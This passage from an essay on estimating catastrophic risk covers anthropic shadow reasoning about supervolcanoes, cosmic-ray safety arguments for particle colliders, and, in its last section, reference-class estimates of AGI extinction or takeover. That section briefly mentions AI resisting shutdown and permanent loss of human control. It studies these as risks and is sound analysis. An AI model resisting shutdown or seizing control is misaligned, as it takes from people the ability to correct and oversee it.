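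In a similar example, David finds ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because he went looking for centenarians and would probably have found some even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be impressive evidence for the diet. The survivorship bias comes from how David chose his sample, and the analogy alone does not show which case resembles human history.

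Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, makes the related point that the same kind of inference applies to any set of things that may have been selected, not only observers. Some selections could still cause bias, so Thomas has to show that the selection in Jack's case does not. He does so by changing an ordinary coin toss into Supervolcano in small steps.

He begins with an example in which Jacob flips a coin to find out how often it lands heads. Jacob's dog sometimes barks when she sees heads, but she never barks during the experiment. Her silence is some evidence that there were few heads, but Jacob has already counted them, so it has no further bearing on the coin's bias. In the same way, the chance that none of ten eruptions was fatal depends on how deadly eruptions are, not on how often they happen.

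Thomas next imagines Jill, a Martian who lives at the same time as Jack and knows everything he knows about Earth. Her planet has no eruptions, so she would have existed whatever happened on Earth, and she could have discovered that its people had died out. She can therefore treat their survival as ordinary evidence. Jack and Jill agree about Earth's history, the odds that an eruption is fatal, and the fact that they both exist. They differ only in that Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill". Thomas sees no reason why that should change anyone's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

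### Why the two effects cancel

Thomas accepts that survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate implies. He objects that survival is also evidence, and that it shifts the estimate in the opposite direction by exactly the same amount.

Suppose life has lasted 100 generations and survived 10 eruptions, each of which had a 10 percent chance of ending it. Jack wants to compare an eruption rate of 0.1 per generation with a rate of 0.2.

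If eruptions have a 0.1 chance of occurring in each generation and life has a 0.9 chance of surviving each one, the chance of a fatal eruption in any generation is 0.01, so life has a 0.99^100 chance of lasting 100 generations. If the chance of an eruption is 0.2, life's chance of lasting that long is 0.98^100. Among survivors, the chance of an eruption in each generation falls to PQ/(1 − P + PQ), where P is the original chance of an eruption and Q is the chance of surviving one. This gives 0.091 when P is 0.1 and 0.184 when P is 0.2. The chance of exactly 10 eruptions among survivors then follows from the binomial formula.

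| Evidence | Probability if the rate is 0.1 | Probability if the rate is 0.2 | Odds in favour of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives 100 generations | 37% | 13% | 2.8 to 1 |
| 10 eruptions, given survival | 12.6% | 0.9% | 14 to 1 |
| Both together | 4.6% | 0.12% | 39 to 1 |
| For comparison, 10 heads in 100 coin flips | 13.2% | 0.34% | 39 to 1 |

If Jack uses only the eruption count and ignores the evidence from survival, he gets odds of 14 to 1 for the lower rate, which is too low. Multiplying by the 2.8 to 1 from survival gives 39 to 1, the same odds he would get from a coin.

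The cancellation is larger in the example with the factor of 5.5. Suppose that survivors look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, and that the chance of surviving any eruption is only 10 percent. Given that they survived, this record is almost four times as likely at an eruption rate of 1/2 per period as at a rate of 1/11, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues had in mind. But survival itself is about 280 times as likely at the lower rate. Together, the record and the fact of survival favour 1/11 by 72 to 1, again the same as for a coin.

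Thomas thinks the 5.5 is the answer to a different question. If Jack knew that the true rate was 1/2, he should expect to find eruptions in about 9 percent of past periods. But if he finds eruptions in 9 percent of periods, it doesn't follow that he should think the true rate is 1/2. Thomas calls this mistake a form of base-rate neglect. A doctor who was almost certain that a patient had a disease may still believe it after a negative test, even though the test is strong evidence against it. Similarly, Jack's eruption count is evidence for a higher rate, but his survival has already made a high rate very unlikely.

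Toby Crisford had found the same cancellation in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He imagined a planet where catastrophes kill nobody but sometimes turn the sky permanently from blue to green. People who still see a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate implies. Yet nobody would think they should correct their records for the sky's colour. One commenter replied that the analogy fails because people can see a green sky but cannot see their own extinction, so the calculation should assume survival, but later withdrew the argument.

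Both versions of the reply assume a complete record of non-fatal eruptions. They address only the anthropic shadow, so a shortage of old eruptions in the geological record still needs a correction like the one Rougier and colleagues made.

### What the reply assumes about existence

The cancellation works only if survival counts as evidence. One could defend the anthropic shadow by arguing that nobody should be surprised to exist, because nobody could have observed their own nonexistence.

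Crisford objects with a game of Russian roulette that uses two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival is no evidence of which gun the player picked, the player should not mind switching guns for a second round. But players who keep the same gun have about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for players who switch. This is a strong argument against treating existence as uninformative in every case, since a rule for estimating risk is of little use if following it makes people more likely to die.

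Thomas's own argument also depends on the seemingly obvious assumption that if an eruption has a known chance of 10 percent, then before seeing the evidence, people should be 10 percent confident in it. This assumption can conflict with another plausible idea when an event changes how many people exist.

To see why, suppose Jacob has forgotten who he is. He knows only that he is a person in one of two possible worlds, one with 10 people and the other with 100, and that a coin toss decided which world exists. His chance of being Jacob is 1 in 10 in the small world and 1 in 100 in the large one, so remembering his name makes the small world 10 times more likely relative to the large one. He therefore can't consistently think the coin was fair both before and after he remembers his name.

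Thomas chooses to match belief to the known chance in the ordinary situation, where people know who they are. He is less concerned with what someone with total amnesia should believe. He argues that everyday reasoning about chance should not depend on how a coin toss might affect the size of future populations. This is sensible, and most people who estimate risks do the same without thinking about it, but philosophers who start from the case of Jacob, who has amnesia, can reach a different answer.

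### Rival rules for reasoning as an observer

Philosophers have proposed several rules for what people should infer from their own existence. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, compare four of them:

- **The self-indication assumption (SIA)** favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, because they give any particular person more chances to exist.
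- **The self-sampling assumption (SSA)** tells people to reason as if chance had picked them from all the observers in some reference class. Here the class consists of observers rather than past disasters.
- **Full non-indexical conditioning** asks how likely it is that someone, somewhere, has exactly the memories that a person has.
- **Full indexical conditioning**, which the three researchers recommend, asks how likely it is that such a person exists and that a random draw from all observers would pick them.

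*How to Select Observers* (2020) describes a related distinction between picking and being. Someone picking a nut from a row of jars must first pick a jar, so each nut in a crowded jar is less likely to be picked than one in a nearly empty jar. SSA selects people the same way, first choosing a world and then someone in it. Under SIA, people in a crowded world don't have this disadvantage, because each additional observer makes that world more likely.

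A small example shows what the rules imply for catastrophes. There are 100 inhabited planets. One hypothesis is that eruptions are mild and people survive to the present on 90 planets. The other is that eruptions are severe and people survive on only 10. The two hypotheses are equally likely at the outset. Every planet had one generation of people in the past, and each planet where people survived has a second, equally large generation alive now. Someone alive now asks which hypothesis is true.

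| Rule | Odds in favour of mild eruptions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chance, as for a Martian watching one planet | 9 to 1 |
| SIA | 9 to 1 |
| SSA, if only one planet has people | 9 to 1 |
| SSA with 100 planets, counting everyone past and present | 5.2 to 1 |
| SSA with 100 planets, counting only people alive now | 1 to 1 |

The full shadow appears only in the last row. There, someone is bound to be alive now on both hypotheses, and everyone in the reference class is a survivor, so survival doesn't favor either hypothesis. Crisford found the same in a more general model. The shadow requires both many inhabited planets and a reference class limited to observers at the same stage of history.

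He considers the choice of that class arbitrary. The class could consist of observers 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began there, or 100,000 years after they started using language. He also points out that Bostrom, who co-wrote *Anthropic Shadow*, had argued elsewhere that a respectable conclusion should not depend much on the choice of reference class.

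Bostrom used that standard to reject the doomsday argument, the reasoning behind the 5.2 to 1 in the table. Severe eruptions leave fewer people in total, so each person alive now makes up a larger share of everyone who has ever lived, which under SSA is evidence for severe eruptions. The same reasoning can suggest that the human future will be short. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses it to put the risk of a global catastrophe above 0.2 percent a year, or about 18 percent over a century. That figure depends little on any particular hazard, and people who reject SSA have no reason to accept it.

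SIA avoids both the shadow and the doomsday argument, but it has a serious drawback: anyone who uses it will strongly prefer theories in which the universe contains a vast number of people, whatever astronomers find. Brewer and colleagues show that full non-indexical conditioning has the same problem. In their example, a woman called Alice has spent her whole life in a cell. Starting from a prior that seems neutral, she would conclude from her own existence alone, with 99.9 percent confidence, that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets.

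Their preferred rule avoids this result. They also argue that the choice of reference class does not matter as long as the class is large enough for the question. To estimate what share of British people are Welsh, for example, Alice must treat herself as randomly chosen from a group that includes everyone in Britain. If the question is how many planets' populations survive, a class that contains only survivors also looks too small. This counts against the last row of the table, although their rule would still give the 5.2 to 1 in the row above.

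### Where a shadow could remain

The argument for an anthropic shadow is stronger for catastrophes that happened before there were any observers. In the example, the people of the past belong to the reference class whether or not their descendants survive. Without them, the only observers are those on planets that survived, and SSA gives odds of 1 to 1 even with the widest possible reference class. Most of the asteroid impacts in Earth's history happened before there were observers, but humans were already alive when Toba erupted.

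The rule Brewer and colleagues recommend supports this. They calculate that if there are a million suitable planets, Alice's existence counts against the hypothesis that each planet has much less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing observers, but is almost no evidence about whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in two. If they are right, our ancestors' survival for hundreds of millions of years would be only weak evidence that planets like ours are safe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had a similar concern about how long observers take to appear. Thomas would answer that Jack's evidence is that life survived on this planet, and that other planets are irrelevant.

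Even this defence works only if all the planets share the same unknown eruption rate. Suppose instead that 50 planets are geologically quiet and 50 are violent, and that observers eventually appear on 45 of the quiet planets and five of the violent ones. Nine out of ten observers then live on a quiet planet, so each should think their own planet is probably quiet. Survival is then evidence of a low eruption rate again, even under SSA with the narrowest class. This version is probably closer to the truth for supervolcanoes, because the eruption rate depends on a planet's own geology.

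People still use the idea without these qualifications. The blogger akarlin (2025) relied on it in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter compared the reasoning to a belief that the soul's psychic power protects civilisation from extinction. The commenter was mocking a different and much less plausible claim, that observers somehow prevent disasters. The shadow, if it exists, affects only what people can learn from the past.

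For supervolcanoes, the dispute makes little practical difference. The correction is at most a factor of 1/Q, where Q is the probability that humanity survives a super-eruption. If Q is 90 percent, a full correction would shorten the estimated interval between super-eruptions from 17,000 years to about 15,300. Even if Q is 50 percent, the interval would be 8,500 years, which is still within the uncertainty range that Rougier and colleagues give. Their estimate also draws on thousands of years of smaller eruptions, which the anthropic shadow does not affect because they did not threaten humanity's survival.

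Our survival is better evidence of how deadly super-eruptions are than of how often they happen. At one every 17,000 years, about 12 should have happened in the 200,000 years since our species appeared. If each had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, our chance of lasting this long would have been about 31 percent, compared with about 0.3 percent if each had a 50 percent chance. Ćirković and colleagues include this effect in a more general version of their model, where a history with many disasters makes it less likely that such disasters are extremely lethal. They also mention that Toba may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. If so, at least one super-eruption came close to killing everyone, but the record as a whole makes it unlikely that super-eruptions usually do.

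The anthropic shadow matters most for a disaster that nobody could survive and whose rate is the same on every planet because it depends on the laws of physics. Such a disaster might have no smaller versions to extrapolate from, and planets would not differ in ways that made survival informative. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to get around this by using the date when the Earth formed.

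## Particle colliders: safety arguments borrowed from nature

A particle collider drives two beams of particles into each other at nearly the speed of light. Each more powerful machine creates conditions that no laboratory has produced before, so it starts with no safety record. With no trials, Laplace's rule of succession gives an implausible 1 in 2 chance of disaster on the first run.

Safety reviewers used cosmic rays as a substitute record. These fast particles from space have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can reach. The reviewers relied on this record for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, which started up in 2000, and again for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva.

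### Three feared outcomes

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues examined three possible disasters in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. The first is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state, and a violent enough disturbance might create a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. The second is a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks. A stable one with a negative charge could attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into strange matter until it had consumed the Earth. The third is a microscopic black hole that swallows the planet from inside.

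Physicists have strong theoretical reasons to dismiss all three. The comparison with cosmic rays is meant to reassure people who worry that the theory is wrong.

Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC research programmes. The corresponding figure is about a billion programmes for the Sun and about 10^31 for all the stars in the visible universe.

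The Earth's record alone puts only a weak limit on the risk. By the rule of three, 100,000 programmes without a disaster give an upper limit of 3 in 100,000 on the probability that the next one causes a disaster. With 8 billion people alive, a risk that high would mean 240,000 expected deaths. The Sun's record lowers the limit to 3 in a billion, or 24 expected deaths. Getting a much smaller limit requires including the records of other stars.

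### Collisions that leave something at rest

Natural collisions also differ from those in a collider in how fast their products move. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus on the Moon, the products fly onward at close to the speed of light. In a collider, two beams with equal and opposite momentum meet head-on, so a product can be almost at rest relative to the Earth. This makes no difference to vacuum decay, since a bubble would grow wherever it formed. But a fast strangelet would probably break apart inside the Moon, while a slow one might survive and settle in the ground.

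Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, used a closer natural match, cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Such collisions are rare, but any slow strangelets they made would drift with the surrounding gas into newly forming stars and destroy them in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, which limited the estimated risk to about 2 in a billion for each year of RHIC operation.

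Jaffe and colleagues described a case in which this limit would not hold. If strangelets lasted longer than about a ten-millionth of a second but decayed before reaching a star, those made in space would be harmless, while one made at RHIC could still do damage. They considered this far-fetched, and ultimately relied on theory rather than the natural record.

The reviewers' safety argument for black holes relies on dense stars. Physicists expect a microscopic black hole to evaporate almost instantly, as Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s, but nobody has observed this directly. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, examined what would happen if one did not evaporate. The Earth or the Sun would have stopped any electrically charged black holes that cosmic rays made, and both still exist. Neutral ones would pass straight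 through them, but white dwarfs and neutron stars, the collapsed remains of dead stars, are dense enough to stop them.

Neutron stars are less useful to the safety argument than they first appeared. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the LHC dispute, explains that their magnetic fields can slow incoming cosmic rays below LHC energies. Much of the argument therefore depends on white dwarfs with suitable density and magnetic fields.

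These microscopic black holes could form only if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity at very short distances. If gravity starts to strengthen at a distance shorter than about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow too slowly to matter within the Sun's lifetime. If it starts at a distance longer than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. The two ranges overlap, so every case falls under at least one of the arguments. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in a star.

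The comparison with nature is weaker for more powerful colliders. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated the test for a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's energy. They could rule out stable charged black holes but not every kind of neutral one. Even in the cases they could not exclude, the black hole would take at least hundreds of thousands of years to consume the Earth, so the collider's own record of safe operation could never rule out such a disaster.

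### Limits mistaken for estimates

Dar and colleagues concluded from their limit that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that this does not follow. If the true risk were at the limit of 2 in a billion a year, one catastrophe would be expected in that time, and the chance of at least one would be 63 percent.

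Jaffe and colleagues had made a similar mistake. In the first version of their review, they said that an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but they withdrew this after Kent objected. Their revised limits, based on the Moon's survival, ran from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000 over RHIC's planned ten years, depending on how strangelets were assumed to form. Even these limits favored the collider. They correspond to a rate at which one dangerous strangelet would be expected on the Moon so far, and the Moon would have had a 37 percent chance of surviving at that rate. A 95 percent confidence limit would be three times as high.

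Kent preferred to convert each limit into expected deaths. Over ten years, the limit from Dar and colleagues allowed a 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people, or 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. He accepted that the true risk might well be zero, but a limit of this kind cannot show that. He argued by analogy with British rules on nuclear waste that the acceptable risk should be well below 1 in 10^15 a year.

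### Using the date of the Earth

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, did not rely on the Earth's survival, because of the anthropic shadow. For strangelets and black holes, they could instead use the survival of other planets and old stars, whose destruction need not have affected us. Vacuum decay leaves no such evidence because its bubble travels at the speed of light. Nobody could see it coming, and all observers would find an intact sky however common vacuum decay was.

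They used the Earth's age instead. Suppose vacuum decay strikes any given region about once every billion years. A region is then about 55 times less likely to survive the first 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang than the first 5.1 billion. Most observers would therefore live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

To turn this into a limit, Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied a model of how many habitable planets formed at each time t by the survival formula e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average interval between disasters. They then calculated what share of planets with observers would have formed as late as the Earth. The time observers need to evolve doesn't affect this share, provided it is the same for early and late planets. With τ at 1.1 billion years, the share would be only 0.1 percent, so they concluded with 99.9 percent confidence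 that sterilising events happen no more than about once per billion years.

For colliders, Tegmark and Bostrom assumed that nature triggers any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator would. From this they calculated a risk of at most 1 in a trillion a year, or less than 0.01 expected deaths a year, though that is still above Kent's strictest standard. The calculation depends on the age of a single planet and a model of planet formation, but they thought better modelling would change the result only modestly.

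Thomas thinks the correction was unnecessary. Tegmark and Bostrom take it as given that observers evolved before any disaster, and then ask only what the Earth's late formation adds. But the absence of vacuum decay here for the whole 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang is also evidence. Its likelihood is e^(−13.7/τ), and the timing of planets and observers adds nothing, because in the model it does not depend on τ. The simpler calculation gives stronger limits:

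| Confidence | Shortest average interval, from the Earth's formation date | Shortest average interval, from survival since the Big Bang |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 billion years | 4.5 billion years |
| 99% | 1.6 billion years | 3.0 billion years |
| 99.9% | 1.1 billion years | 2.0 billion years |

The two limits differ by less than a factor of two, so the dispute matters much less for estimating the risk than for the philosophy. Someone who believes in the anthropic shadow can use the weaker limit and still conclude that natural vacuum decay is extremely rare.

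A future collider might create conditions that have never occurred in nature. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculates that starting vacuum decay would take about 1,000 overlapping Higgs bosons. Two colliding particles would almost never produce that arrangement at any energy, so he considers cosmic-ray collisions safe. But he also finds that collisions of many such particles at once have never happened in nature, so the natural record would not cover a machine designed to produce them. Such a machine would need nearly a million times the LHC's energy.

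For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 105 physicists and received 20 replies. On average, respondents gave a 45.6 percent chance that vacuum decay is physically possible and, if it is, an 18.8 percent chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger it. Almost nobody held a view close to the second average, since 11 of the 20 answered zero and several answered 90 percent or more. Four respondents reasoned that anything technology could trigger would already have happened naturally, an assumption that Strumia's calculation casts doubt on. Stone and colleagues stress that the survey has no bearing on the safety of existing or planned colliders.

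### When the safety argument may be wrong

Mangano, who also worked on CERN's safety review, once spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a way to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

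P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if it is. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) = about 0.000001.

The risk is one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Even if the physicists refined their argument until it gave one in a trillion, the total risk would hardly change. Doubt about an argument can also lower a risk estimate, but almost any alternative to an estimate this close to zero is higher.

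The other two inputs are much harder to obtain. To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues started with retractions of biomedical papers. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite hospital studies in which 1 to 2 percent of drug doses were wrong. Physics calculations can also be wrong, even when the stakes are high. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers overlooked a reaction and got a yield of 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted.

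The reference class problem arises again here, because a collider safety review gets more checking than an ordinary medical paper but may also involve more steps. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the strangelet argument of Dar and colleagues, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of at least one error. But many errors would not change the conclusion. Ord and colleagues' main example of a flawed collider argument is the failure to allow for the anthropic shadow. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this and found no serious danger, and if Thomas is right, the omission was not a flaw.

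The chance of catastrophe given a flaw is harder still. Ord and colleagues thought it would be too bold to put this below 0.15 percent for the LHC without a substantial argument. But a mistake in a safety argument is not evidence of danger. Jaffe and colleagues noted that the odd assumptions needed to defeat the cosmic-ray limits would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. If the argument fails, people should return roughly to what they would have believed without it, which is a prior, and they may disagree about that by many orders of magnitude. The result depends heavily on their choice, even when the report's own figure is always one in a billion:

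| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The formula is therefore more useful for exposing false precision than for producing a number. People can also trust guesses more than they should. Kent recounts that the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of destroying the world had exceeded three in a million, but calculations had put it slightly lower. The Los Alamos analysis contained no such probability, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on it, suggested that Compton had made the figure up.

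Adding independent arguments is more useful than guessing at the reliability of one. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Arguments often share assumptions, however, and Kent warns that the theoretical and cosmic-ray arguments about strangelets do. For black holes, a shared assumption helps, because the theory that predicts evaporation is closely related to the theory that predicts the loss of electric charge. If both are wrong, the black holes stay charged, and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped those made by cosmic rays. The argument from dense stars is needed only if black holes lose their charge but do not evaporate, and Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which that happens.

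## AI risk from reference classes, and the objection that none exists

The collider reviewers could use cosmic rays as evidence because similar collisions already occur in nature. There is no natural precedent for a machine more capable than people, so anyone estimating the probability that such a machine will destroy or displace humanity has to rely on less similar events or reason through the steps by which it might happen.

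The fullest attempt to estimate AI risk from reference classes is *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by Zach Freitas-Groff (2023). It concerns superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would outperform people at most kinds of thinking. Freitas-Groff looked for classes of events to which the arrival of AGI could belong, then measured how often those events had ended in extinction or something like it, and what share of the available resources the newcomer took. He calls the work rough and non-academic, and he expected readers to adjust the results.

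### Six classes and their averages

Five of the classes give a figure for extinction over fifty years.

| Class | What Freitas-Groff counted | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of other species that died out because of them | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Earlier inventions that could have looked threatening | Chance that the next one causes extinction, given that none has | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
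| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of an incident that kills 8 billion people | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance that one of them causes extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

The sixth class is governments and corporations, which can be more intelligent than any one of their members. Freitas-Groff used it only to estimate control over resources. (The row for existing AI systems contains a slip, since no average can exceed the maximum. The maximum appears to be his ten-year figure.)

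He gave the most weight to newly capable species, then to other proposed causes of extinction, and far less to the rest. His estimates of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes. The overall arithmetic mean was about 4 percent and the geometric mean about 0.03 percent.

The two averages differ by a factor of more than 100, so the choice of average matters as much as the choice of class. Suppose one class suggests a risk of 10 percent and another, equally credible, suggests 0.001 percent. The arithmetic mean is about 5 percent and the geometric mean is 0.1 percent. If the weights are degrees of belief that each class gives the right frequency, the arithmetic mean is the probability of extinction, because a 50 percent chance of a 10 percent risk is already a 5 percent risk. In that case,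 the 4 percent figure is the better summary, but it depends almost entirely on the few classes with high estimates.

Freitas-Groff's range for the share of current human resources that AGI would control was 5 to 60 percent, with means of 16 and 26 percent. Most of the inputs are shares, such as the half of all land that humans use or the 44 percent of American GDP that governments spend, so the range does not measure the chance of a takeover. AI could run half the economy while people still decided what it did. Freitas-Groff expected the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of human control, to fall between his figures for extinction and for control of resources, so it could be almost anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 60 percent.

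The estimates for consumer products vary so widely because they depend on what Freitas-Groff counts as a defect. In the United States, 58.5 percent of car models face a recall within 50 years of production, and 1.35 percent of new drugs leave the market because of a safety problem. The lowest estimate is the chance of dying from recalled meat, about 2 in 10 billion. The highest estimate is nearly 3 billion times larger, and Freitas-Groff considers the class one of his least informative.

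### Species displaced by more capable ones

People who worry about AI often compare it to the arrival of humans among other animals. Freitas-Groff found that about half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out shortly after humans reached them. But humans are an extreme case, since no other ape or primate is known to have caused an extinction. He therefore also calculated averages for apes and for primates by dividing the human figure by the number of species or genera in each group.

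| What died out, or may do so | Humans alone | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 17% | 0.9% |
| All mammal species, projected over 100 years | 16% | 2% | 0.04% |

The extinctions are the same across each row, so the figure for megafauna species falls by a factor of 450 only because the class of newcomers grows from one species to 450. Averaging over all primates corrects for the bias of picking humans because they did so much damage. But it also treats AGI as a typical primate, although AGI would by definition be more capable than humans, the most capable primates.

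The victims are also an unrepresentative group, because large animals breed slowly and attract hunters. Only about 6 percent of all mammal species are known to have died out in the past 126,000 years, compared with half of the megafauna. Humans share some of the mammoth's weaknesses but are far more numerous and widespread, and we can't tell from this reference class which matters more.

These extinctions took thousands of years, so Freitas-Groff had to decide how many could happen in fifty years. He gave half the weight to ordinary time, in which AGI would cause essentially no extinctions within that period, and half to time measured in computations, in which it could repeat all of human history. This choice alone halves the figures based on humans. He also noted that humans eliminated 62 to 80 percent of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11 to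 26 percent in Africa and Eurasia. He compared this to the worry that AI might improve too fast for people to adapt.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) found the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will choose many features of the AI they build.

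Freitas-Groff acknowledged that AI would not hunt people or compete with them for food the way humans did with other animals. He argued that hunting, disease and overharvesting are examples of a species using its surroundings without regard for its neighbours, and that AI might do the same. But the two sides disagree about whether AI would disregard people. The extinction of the mammoths is better evidence of what could happen if people lost control of a more capable and indifferent AI than of how likely they are to lose control.

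### Earlier inventions and industrial revolutions

Past inventions have one obvious advantage as a class, which is that people made them on purpose and could change or restrict them. Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked those for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction. None of them had caused it. With Jeffreys's prior, which puts more weight on chances near zero and near one, the probability that the next such invention causes extinction after n harmless ones is

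1/(2 + 2n).

His fifty-year figures imply about nine categories of threatening invention, which gives an estimate of 5 percent. Counting each invention separately raises n to about 81 and lowers the estimate to 0.6 percent. The answer depends on what counts as one trial, as it did for the seismologists and their ten quiet years.

He also solved (1 − p)^n = 0.01 to find the chance of catastrophe per invention at which a clean record would have only a 1 percent probability. That chance is 40 percent with nine categories and 5.5 percent with 81 inventions. The harmlessness of past inventions is therefore good evidence against near-certain doom but weak evidence against a risk of several percent.

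It is also weak evidence for such a risk. Before any invention has been tried, n is zero and the formula gives a 50 percent chance that the first one ends humanity. The blogger titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a man called Ed, who knows nothing about supervolcanoes. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 percent sure that Yellowstone will not have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, so he says 5 percent. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. The 5 percent from nine categories of invention likewise comes mostly from a prior meant to express ignorance. Freitas-Groff thought his extinction figures for inventions were probably too high.

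One person chose the list with hindsight. People at the time may have feared fewer of these inventions, or different ones. None of the older inventions could make plans or resist being switched off, and those abilities are the main reason for treating AI as a special danger.

The Industrial Revolution is another common comparison. It shows that technology can change nearly everyone's life without killing everyone, but it gives no frequency, because people call a technology revolutionary only after it has changed the world. Estimating a frequency requires also counting the inventions that might have changed the world but didn't. Freitas-Groff estimates the chance that an invention transforms the world at 18 percent if he counts only inventions that looked potentially transformative, and 1.3 percent if he counts all historic inventions. Neither figure is the chance that the transformation goes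 badly.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They object to treating it as "akin to a separate species". Whether to use displaced species or earlier technologies as the reference class is much of the dispute about AI risk itself, because the choice depends on whether people expect AI to act on its own goals or to remain a tool.

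### Failed prophecies of doom

Sceptics sometimes group warnings about AI with earlier predictions that the world was about to end. Carlsmith notes that the psychologist Steven Pinker collected dire and false predictions about nuclear proliferation and catastrophe. A milder version of the objection is about the kind of argument being made. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turns Carlsmith's report into an interactive model, describes readers who find no particular flaw in the case for AI risk but distrust it as "a bit abstract and a bit conjunctive", because in their experience such arguments often turn out to be wrong in unexpected ways.

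Like warnings about AI, all these predictions of unprecedented disaster were reached by reasoning. The reference class includes them regardless of how good the reasoning was, so a preacher's date for the Last Judgement counts as much as a physicist's calculation.

Every list of prophecies of human extinction that anyone can read contains only failures, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. This selection effect may seem to make such a list worthless as evidence.

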